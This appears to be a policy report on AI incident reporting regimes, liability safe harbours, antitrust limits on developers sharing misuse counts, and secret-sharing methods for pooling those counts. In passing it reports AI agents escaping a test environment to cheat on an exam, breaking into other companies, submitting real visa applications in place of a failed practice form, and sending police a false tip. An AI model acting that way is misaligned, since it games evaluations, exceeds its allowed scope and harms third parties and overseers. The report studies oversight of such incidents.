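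- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, which researches AI policy. The definitions suggest why. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment to cheat on an exam. But that clause also requires the agents to have deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

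This threshold will limit what the public learns from California's yearly report. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That would be the closest thing yet to an official count of AI incidents. But if the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, the other break-ins of that summer probably didn't either, and the first report could show few incidents or none. Readers could easily take a zero to mean that nothing went wrong. The report will also omit nearly all misuse attempts, because a refused request, such as one for ransomware, is not a critical safety incident.

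New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang welcome the act but object that it defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where a company deploys it and which tools it can use. They also warn that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

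The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, even though it fell below California's reporting threshold. Incident counts based on official records would therefore differ between the two places. Reporting to a government also does not by itself warn other developers, and GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

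Deadlines that run from discovery can also start long after an incident. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, so a 15-day limit would have started about seven months after the event. If a developer never searches its records, the deadline never starts. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, so that someone could at least search it later. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

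### The federal channels

The federal government has no general reporting law for AI incidents, but in October 2026 it issued both voluntary guidance and a demand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends in its last three practices that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

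According to The Vanguard USA, notifying the government means meeting any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily telling CAISSI and the National Security Agency about control incidents and near misses. The practices also ask developers to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. If an agent breaks into another company, this could lead to reports to three agencies, none of which is responsible for producing a total. NIST's announcement of its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

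The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump set up at the start of October. One of Anthropic's models had been filling out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, and that Anthropic itself reported them to the government. The department processed none of the applications.

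The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The statement specified no penalty and came with no known way of checking compliance. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". For now the demand rests on political pressure, which may be considerable, since the same government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

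The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk. The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they would be due around the start of February 2027.

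The process was still being set up when officials met the accord's signatories on December 3. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by January 31. CNA lists no date for incident reporting.

CISA, which already receives cybersecurity reports, is not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Those operators are among the most likely victims of a serious incident, so a process that collects reports only from developers would miss much of the damage.

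### A candid report as evidence

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers can use these details to prevent similar failures. Hoefer points out that the same details are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when.

The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police shows how this could happen. Anthropic noticed its model's July message only in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Those dates would help other developers judge their own monitoring. They also let the police criticise Anthropic for a delay of about two months. If someone had been hurt, a lawyer could show a jury the same dates.

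On September 30, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to fight rogue agents (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Companies would probably take more care, but heavier liability also increases the legal risk of reporting an incident honestly.

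Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer discovers its model broke into another company, which hasn't noticed. If the developer reports the break-in, claims and legal fees will cost it $10 million. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the facts will come out anyway and cost it $20 million. The expected cost of silence is $6 million (0.3 × $20 million), so a developer that cared only about money would say nothing.

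Policymakers could change this result in several ways:

- Make reporting cheaper. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of a prompt report to $5 million, reporting costs less than silence.
- Punish concealment. If getting caught costs $40 million, the expected cost of silence rises to $12 million.
- Make discovery likelier. If outside investigators raise the chance of discovery to 60%, silence also costs $12 million.

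Real companies have other motives, and Anthropic published its break-ins without any promise of protection. But a scheme also needs reports from less willing companies. For them, the chance of discovery may be well below 30%, since victims can miss a break-in, as two of the victims in Anthropic's cases did.

### Safe harbours

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. The main design choice is what the pilot protects. The broadest version would protect a developer that reported promptly from any fine or lawsuit over the incident itself. In the example, the hacked company would then have to pay for the developer's mistake, which is hard to justify.

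A narrower version would protect only the report. A plaintiff could not use it in court but could still sue using other evidence, such as the system's logs. This would reassure developers less, because a report could still alert people to an incident they might otherwise never have discovered. It fits well with GovAI's other recommendations, which include independent investigations of serious cases and rules on preserving data. If those rules require developers to keep the logs, victims don't need the company's own account to prove their case.

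A safe harbour should also have limits. It could exclude deliberate harm, late reports and failures that a developer has already reported but not fixed. GovAI would separately require developers to plan repairs and have someone check that the repairs are carried out.

It may be hard to tell whether a pilot has worked. Serious incidents are rare, so a rise from two reports to five in a year could be due to chance or to an increase in incidents. Near misses are more common and would give a better test, especially if the collector also recorded how soon each report arrived and how much detail it contained.

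### The task force's advice on liability

In November the Super Intelligence Force recommended some relief from liability, but accounts differ on who would get it. An administration official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News repeated that account in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which described the recommendation as a turn from threats to incentives.

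CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* gave a different account, based on a statement from the administration. At the November 12 meeting, officials discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers was a separate item. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

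The narrower reading, that the advice is for organisations that are attacked, is more likely. Geller quotes the task force as referring to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes the victims of attacks, not the developers of the systems that carried them out. In a case like the OpenAI attack, the advice would help Hugging Face but not OpenAI, because a developer would benefit only if it were attacked itself.

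Even on Bloomberg's account, the protection would be too weak to treat as a safe harbour. The task force can ask federal agencies to hold back from legal action, but its advice does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A 12-month limit is also short compared with a lawsuit, so a developer that reported in month 11 could face a different policy before its case reached a judge.

The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the act's liability and antitrust protections with giving companies the confidence to share threat intelligence, and with the growth of industry sharing centres such as FS-ISAC. The protection is strongest for information sent through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. But the act deals with cybersecurity threats, so it would probably cover a stolen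 password or a technique for breaking into a model but not a quarterly count of romance scams. The act was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

### An AI sharing centre

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first such centre not tied to a specific sector. It would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, the group that a developers' forum reaches least well. Companies already know how such centres work, and a government-run one could use the strong protections of the 2015 law while it remains in force.

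A centre that serves no single sector may be a poor choice for collecting counts because, like FS-ISAC, it would circulate warnings, which can't be added up to give a total. Its members may also find it harder to agree on categories, since a hospital and a power company use AI for different things and worry about different failures. And much of the misuse that developers see, such as fraud against individuals, does not threaten infrastructure.

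The federal government has meanwhile built something similar for software flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It collects flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and helps to get them fixed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the clearinghouse and the proposed sharing centre as parts of one long-term structure. Gold Eagle does not collect AI incidents, but an incident collector would need to remove duplicates in the same way. Companies considering Gold Eagle also face open questions about liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so it does not offer a solution to those problems that an incident collector could copy.

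### A threat fusion centre

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, in which government and company staff with security clearances would combine secret intelligence with what developers see in their own systems. It would focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A developer might notice an odd series of questions about a virus without knowing that an intelligence agency is already watching the person asking them, and the agency might not know about the questions. Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computer systems and cleared staff to combine these two kinds of information.

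The argument is strong for this small set of very dangerous cases. Developers cannot design good safeguards against state weapons programmes if everything known about those programmes is secret, and the Forum cannot give them access to that information. Hersman wants the centre to complement existing sharing, including the Forum's.

The centre would be a poor general collector of reports. Its analysts would want to know who asked a question, which an aggregate count can leave out. Users have reason to object if their conversations go to intelligence agencies. Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check the civil liberties protections that Hersman calls for, and hard for the centre to publish results. Foreign developers and many researchers would probably be unable to get clearance. The centre would also depend on trust between government and developers, which Hersman believes has run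 low.

### Whether voluntary sharing should trigger a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting duties would make companies hold back from a voluntary exchange. This is partly right, but an example shows where it is no longer true.

Developer A finds that one of its test environments is open to the internet, but doesn't yet know whether any model has used the opening. If warning the other members triggered a legal deadline, A's lawyers would want to investigate before anyone sent the warning, and Developer B would lose several days in which it could have checked its own environments. The Forum is right that the warning should not create a duty. B also should not have to report A's problem to a regulator merely because it received the warning.

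On Thursday, A discovers that a model used the opening to hack a hospital. If the law requires companies to report such incidents, A should have to report this one even if it warned others on Monday. If the law exempted everything a company had shared through the Forum, A could avoid reporting by telling its competitors first. The duty should therefore depend on the event and when A discovered it, regardless of whether A belongs to an exchange.

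Whether A's message can later be used as evidence is harder to decide. If A left the environment open from Monday to Thursday, the message proves that A knew about the danger. Protecting the message but not the underlying logs would again be a reasonable compromise, because the hospital could still use the logs to show how long the environment was open.

American banks already combine voluntary sharing under section 314(b) with a duty to file suspicious activity reports with the government. Take-up of section 314(b) is low, which would support the Forum's position if the filing duty were the reason, but nobody has shown that it is. The Forum has published no evidence of how much sharing a duty to report would deter, and its members have an obvious interest in avoiding one.

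Recent experience also suggests that voluntary disclosure is not enough. The Forum's agreement was in force throughout the period after the Hugging Face attack, but CNA reported that companies often disclosed other break-ins weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### Separate collectors for counts and incidents

Different kinds of reports should go to different bodies. The Forum can keep passing urgent warnings, such as those about jailbreaks, between its members, since speed matters most for these and the members already trust it. Reports of serious incidents with outside victims should go to a government agency, because only the state can force a reluctant company to report and can investigate what the company leaves out.

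An independent third party is the best collector for near misses and quarterly counts. A count, such as 420 ransomware attempts, reveals little about who knew what and when, so it creates a much smaller liability problem than a full account of an incident. Developers may therefore accept a legal duty to submit counts more readily than a duty to explain every failure. The law already requires companies to report to NCMEC, a private body, and a similar law could cover every large developer and give the collector public funding.

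The law would still have to protect the figures. A plaintiff who obtained a developer's returns could argue that 420 attempts in one quarter put the company on notice. Without protection, the safest choice for the developer would be to improve its detectors more slowly so that it counted fewer attempts.

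## What antitrust law allows competitors to exchange

If Congress ordered developers to send counts to a third party, they would face little antitrust risk by complying. No such law exists, so a scheme started today would be a voluntary agreement among rivals to exchange information, and competition authorities could investigate it. In April 2026, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, about news that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information about copied models. Assefi would not discuss the case but said the division monitors such matters in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

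AI developers can probably share a quarterly total of misuse attempts legally in both the US and the EU if an outside body collects the figures and the developers learn nothing about one another's prices, customers or plans. They cannot be sure, because the US agencies have withdrawn the rule that once made companies nearly certain such exchanges were legal.

### Illegal exchanges without a price agreement

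Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to exchange information can violate it even if the companies never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which together shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the southeastern US, told one another on request what they had last charged or quoted a customer. Each remained free to set its own price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a company that knew a rival's price usually matched it. A seller that has to guess its rival's price might offer $90 to be sure of an order, but one that knows the rival quoted $98 can offer $98 too.

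Courts judge most information exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal without looking at the effects.

The leading recent case concerns Agri Stats, a company that collected prices, output and costs from chicken, turkey and pork producers and sold them reports based on the data. The Justice Department and six states alleged that producers used the reports to find opportunities to raise prices. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs treated the exchange itself as the violation, not merely as evidence of a secret price-fixing deal. Agri Stats agreed to settle in May 2026, so the court did not rule on whether the reports were illegal.

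EU law is at least as strict. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official confirmed in March 2026 that the Commission can act against an exchange without proving a formal agreement. Under the Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, even a single exchange may be enough for it to act. The Commission presumes that a company that receives a rival's strategic information and stays in the market will use that information. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become safe to share.

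American and European authorities look at much the same features:

| Feature | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk | Quarterly misuse count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Prices, costs, output, plans | Technical or safety matters | Safety, unless it also reveals how much each service is used |
| Age | Current or future | Old | A few months old |
| Detail | Figures for each company | A total over many companies | A total over six |
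| Market | A few large firms | Many firms | A few large developers |
| Access | Participants only | Anyone | Depends on the design |

Using a third party lowers the risk but does not remove it. Agri Stats was a third party, and in February 2026 the UK's competition authority began investigating suspected information sharing among hotel chains through a data company.

An EU case closer to AI incident sharing is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared customers' credit records. The Court of Justice held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot tell which of them supplied a record, and every lender can use the register on equal terms. An AI scheme could meet the last two conditions but probably not the first. Concentration may matter less for misuse data, though, because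 a credit record affects what a lender offers a particular customer, while a count of ransomware attempts gives a developer little reason to change its prices.

The number of conversations each developer handles is more sensitive than its count of misuse attempts, because it is close to a measure of output. A rival that saw those figures every month could tell whose product was growing and whose price cut had worked. The collector needs the figures to calculate attempts per million conversations, so it should receive them in confidence and publish only a combined rate.

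### The withdrawn safety zone

In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge an exchange that met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each published figure.
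- No company supplied more than 25% of a figure, by weight.
- Nobody receiving the results could identify an individual company's data.

The agencies wrote the conditions for health care, but companies in other industries also relied on them, and courts and enforcers applied them there too. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* (2023) reported that the Justice Department withdrew its support on February 3, 2023. The FTC followed that July. A Justice Department official had called the guidance outdated. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but companies can no longer rely on the agencies' promise.

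The Agri Stats settlement is now the best guide to what the Justice Department will accept. The table applies both sets of conditions to the earlier example, in which six developers report 420, 260, 150, 90, 50 and 30 misuse attempts.

| | Old safety zone | Agri Stats settlement | Six-developer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | Over three months | At least 45 days on average, or 90 for some production data | Depends on the publication date |
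| Contributors | At least five | At least three | Six |
| Largest share | 25% | 70% | 42% |
| Detail | No identifiable contributor | No production, cost or labour data for one company or site | One total |
| Access | No condition | All interested US buyers, on fair terms | Depends on the design |

The count fails the old 25% test because the two largest developers each supply more than 25% of the attempts, with the second supplying 26%. Leaving out the largest would raise the second's share to 45% (260 of 580 attempts). For the largest developer's share to fall to 25%, the others would have to supply another 680 attempts, bringing the total to 1,680. A simple total may never pass the test in a market with two dominant companies. An unweighted average of the six developers' rates might pass, because each rate would have a weight of one-sixth, but it would not show how many attempts there were.

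The age condition is easier to meet. When a quarter ends, attempts spread evenly over it are on average about 45 days old. If the collector followed ORX's timetable and published eight weeks later, the average age would be about 100 days, which satisfies either Agri Stats limit. But the newest reports would be only 56 days old. To meet the old condition for every report, the collector would have to wait until just over three months after the quarter ended. Quarterly totals are no use in an emergency, so the extra five weeks would do little harm.

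The access rule in the Agri Stats settlement conflicts with reciprocity, which would require developers to share information in order to receive it. The U.S. Department of Justice considered reports available only to meat producers more harmful than public ones, and it let an Agri Stats subsidiary continue its price reports partly because all interested parties could get them. A scheme for sharing misuse information that reserves some results for members should therefore let any developer join on the same terms.

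These limits bind only Agri Stats, and a scheme that meets them is not automatically lawful. In a 2024 case about pork, the Justice Department argued that aggregating data does not by itself protect an exchange. In February 2026, in a case about frozen potatoes, it argued that courts should ask whether an exchange would tend to suppress competition, even if the data are anonymous, aggregated and old. Sharing misuse counts probably would not tend to suppress competition, because the counts are not about price, output or cost. The Agri Stats limits were meant for information that is much more useful to a cartel than misuse counts are.

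### Sharing cyber threats

On April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical details, such as a malware signature or a way to block the malware, which help defenders but reveal little about a company's prices or plans. The statement explains how the agencies apply antitrust law but does not create an exemption from it.

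Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or limit a cyber threat. The act does not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets, organise a boycott, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

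Like the act's liability protection, the exemption would probably cover sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to break into computers, but not sharing a count of incidents. Even a count of only hacking attempts would almost certainly fall outside it, because the number does not help anyone recognise or stop a particular attack. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is a doubtful case, because it does not threaten a computer system.

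As of December 5, 2026, the act was in force but due to expire on December 11. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again earlier in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it through temporary funding bills. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

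The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, an attempt to begin debate on it failed in July. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the majority leader, John Thune, took the first step on December 3 towards a vote on a package that would fund the government and could include the defence bill. Negotiators were still working on the text.

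If the act lapses, its protections will continue for information that companies shared while it was in force. For anything they share later, companies will have to rely on the 2014 statement. The change would matter little for collecting incident counts, but more for the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and attackers' methods.

### The dispute over a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow their work on the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He suggested that companies could agree on safety checks that a model must pass before development continues, or on limits to the computing power used for training. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk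 of SpaceX joined the call for a slowdown the same day.

Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about it. The two companies' positions may be closer than they sound. Lehane was defending talks about safety, while the essay also proposed joint limits on development. Such limits carry a much greater legal risk than safety talks or pooling counts.

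FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized the request for an exemption. Speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. Large companies can afford to comply with regulations that might keep a start-up out of the market, and an exemption would then let them cooperate behind that barrier. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also opposed special treatment for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

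Smaller companies fear being excluded. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Some lawmakers also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Counting incidents jointly could put small developers at a disadvantage too. If taking part cost $1 million a year in staff and software, and large customers began to insist on buying from members, a start-up that could not pay might lose business, while a giant developer would barely notice the cost. The large developers could also choose definitions that suit their own monitoring systems. It would help to base fees on revenue, offer small companies a simpler form, and give outsiders a say in the definitions.

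The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson. On September 17, Stanley Woodward, who now oversees its antitrust division, said that any leading AI developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the department was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators by October, and described the exemption they wanted as broad and as a way to slow development together.

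In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. It gives neither names nor numbers, so it is only a rough guide to expert opinion. If guidance could settle whether developers may jointly slow releases, it should also be able to settle the much easier question of whether they may share incident counts.

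### No new guidance yet

As of December 5, neither agency appears to have issued new guidance on what AI developers may exchange. The Justice Department published a memo on AI two days earlier, but it concerns how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The article does not mention sharing between competitors.

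In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia responded that they opposed exceptions for particular industries and considered information sharing a priority, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

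Without waiting for general guidance, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed scheme. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reported in August that the department had recently resumed issuing these letters. A scheme to publish counts would suit this procedure because its designers can specify in advance which figures it would publish. A letter would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, although a court might find it persuasive.

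### Counting misuse and slowing development

A joint slowdown raises a different legal problem from information sharing because it restricts what companies produce. Courts may treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as automatically illegal, whatever its motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on members competing on price by saying that cheap engineering could lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers that agreed to delay new models would face the same difficulty if they argued that competition makes AI unsafe.

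Developers that share a count of misuse incidents can each decide how to respond to it, but they could also use it to coordinate a slowdown. Suppose that attempts to get help with biological weapons double in a year. One developer delays its next model, another strengthens its safeguards, and a third does nothing. If each decides alone, antitrust law is unlikely to be a problem. But if they all agree to release nothing until the total falls below 500, they have made an agreement about output and are using the count to enforce it.

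Members should be equally careful about joint punishments. A developer may decide on its own to stop using a testing contractor after reading about its repeated failures, but if six developers agree to stop using it, the contractor could sue them for organising a boycott.

### A checklist for a lawful scheme

1. State the safety purpose in writing, and collect only the figures it requires.
2. Give the work to an independent collector, and let no member see another's return.
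3. Exclude prices, costs, customer names, release dates, training plans and computing capacity.
4. Keep each developer's conversation volume confidential, and publish only combined rates.
5. Publish totals more than three months after the quarter ends, and send urgent warnings through a separate channel.
6. Require at least five contributors to every published figure, and get legal advice on any figure where one contributor exceeds 25%.
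7. Admit any developer on the same terms, with fees that a small company can afford, and make the main totals public.
8. Let each member decide alone how to respond. Have a lawyer attend meetings, and keep minutes.
9. Ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before collecting any data, and get separate advice on EU law.

A scheme that followed this list could still raise antitrust problems. Regular meetings give rivals opportunities to discuss other subjects, and an engineer might mention an unannounced product while explaining a rise in misuse. The minutes would then be evidence against everyone who stayed at the meeting and used the information.

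The Justice Department could also change its position under new leadership, as it did on the safety zone. Advance clearance is harder to get in Europe, where companies normally have to assess their own agreements, but the European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions.

Private lawsuits are harder to prevent, because a company or customer that proves an antitrust injury in a US court can recover three times its losses. A start-up that lost sales after failing to qualify for membership could plausibly sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to actual losses for some joint research projects that notify the government. Holland & Knight says the Act would give partial protection to a slowdown. Pooling and analysing safety data looks more like research, so the scheme's lawyers should check whether it qualifies.

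## Adding up counts without showing them

Developers can most easily keep their returns hidden from one another by sending them to a collector that every member trusts. In the earlier example, six developers report 420, 260, 150, 90, 50 and 30 misuse attempts, and the collector gives them the total, 1,000. The credit registers and ORX work in much the same way. Because the collector can read each figure, it can also query any that look suspicious.

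The drawback is that one organisation holds everybody's figures. A hacker who breaks into its systems gets all six returns, an employee could send a file to the wrong address, and a plaintiff's lawyer would know whom to subpoena. Companies often refused to report their losses from cyberattacks to a trusted third party because they feared theft and accidental disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. With it, the members can get their total without showing anyone their returns.

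### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose three organisations each run a server. The first developer can use secret sharing to contribute its count of 420 without revealing it to any of them. The arithmetic is modulo 10,000, so totals roll over from 9,999 to 0, like a four-digit mileage counter.

1. The developer picks two random numbers between 0 and 9,999, say 7,313 and 2,208.
2. It works out the third number that brings the counter to 420. This is 899, because 7,313 + 2,208 + 899 = 10,420, and the counter drops the 10,000.
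3. It sends one of the three numbers, called shares, to each server.
4. The other developers do the same, and each server adds up the six shares it holds.
5. The servers publish their sums, and anyone can add these to get the total.

| Developer's secret count | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 7,313 | 2,208 | 899 |
| 260 | 1,954 | 6,071 | 2,235 |
| 150 | 8,460 | 5,127 | 6,563 |
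| 90 | 3,096 | 918 | 6,076 |
| 50 | 5,582 | 9,740 | 4,728 |
| 30 | 641 | 3,377 | 6,012 |
| **Sum on the counter** | **7,046** | **7,441** | **6,513** |

The three sums add up to 21,000, which the counter shows as 1,000. The counter has to be large enough for any possible total number of attempts, since 10,400 would show as 400.

Servers A and B cannot work out the first developer's figure even if they combine their shares, 7,313 and 2,208. The missing share could be anything, so every count from 0 to 9,999 remains equally possible. If all three operators collude, they can reconstruct every developer's figure. The members therefore need to be confident that at least one operator will refuse to collude, and they should pick operators with different interests, such as a university, an accounting firm and a public body.

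This version stops working if one server loses its data. Another kind of secret sharing avoids that by hiding the number on a line. The line starts at 420 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 1,300, and the developer gives the three servers the next three points: 1,720, 3,020 and 4,320. Any two servers can use their points to find the slope and follow the line back to 420, but one point alone fits a line from any starting number. (Real systems do this modulo a prime number, which makes the secrecy exact.) The servers can still add their shares, and the total can be recovered if one server fails, but two colluding servers can now expose a return.

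*SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2010) used shares of this second kind to pool network security data. Their secrecy does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so faster computers cannot break it. But the shares travel over connections protected by ordinary encryption, and someone who recorded enough of the traffic and broke that encryption could put the shares back together.

### Adding without servers

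Developers can also get a total without servers. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a method for banks in which every pair privately swaps random numbers. Each bank then adds the random numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts those it sent, and publishes the result.

Suppose only the first three developers take part, again with a counter that rolls over at 10,000:

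| | First developer | Second developer | Third developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret count | 420 | 260 | 150 |
| Random numbers received | 500 and 2,400 | 3,100 and 1,900 | 700 and 4,000 |
| Random numbers sent | 3,100 and 700 | 500 and 4,000 | 2,400 and 1,900 |
| Published figure | 9,520 | 760 | 550 |

The published figures add up to 10,830, or 830 on the counter, which is the true total. Every random number cancels out because one member added it and another subtracted it. If the second and third developers collude, they can recover the first one's 420, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own counts from the total. With six developers, five would have to collude to learn the sixth's count.

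The method fails unless every developer publishes its figure. If the third developer swaps random numbers and then publishes nothing, its numbers stay in the other two figures and make the sum meaningless. The other two would have to start again without it.

Abbe and colleagues wanted to give the public early warning of financial crises. Before the crisis of 2007–2009, nobody outside the insurer AIG could see how much risk it had concentrated in credit default swaps, a form of insurance against defaults. They demonstrated their method on real-estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. These figures were already public, so the test showed that the arithmetic worked but not that banks would use the method on confidential data.

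Abbe and colleagues expected the financial industry to adopt such measures quickly and voluntarily because they cost little. They also argued that banks would have less reason to lie if nobody could see their individual figures. But the credit registers and loss-data pools described earlier still send readable records to a collector, partly because supervisors want to examine individual loans and losses. The argument about honesty is also weaker for AI developers, which may want the industry's total to look low even if nobody can see their own counts.

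### Checking a number that nobody can see

A developer can spoil a hidden sum with an impossible number. On the four-digit counter, 9,700 is the same as −300. If the first developer submitted 9,700 instead of 420, the total would fall from 1,000 to 280, and the servers could not identify the cause.

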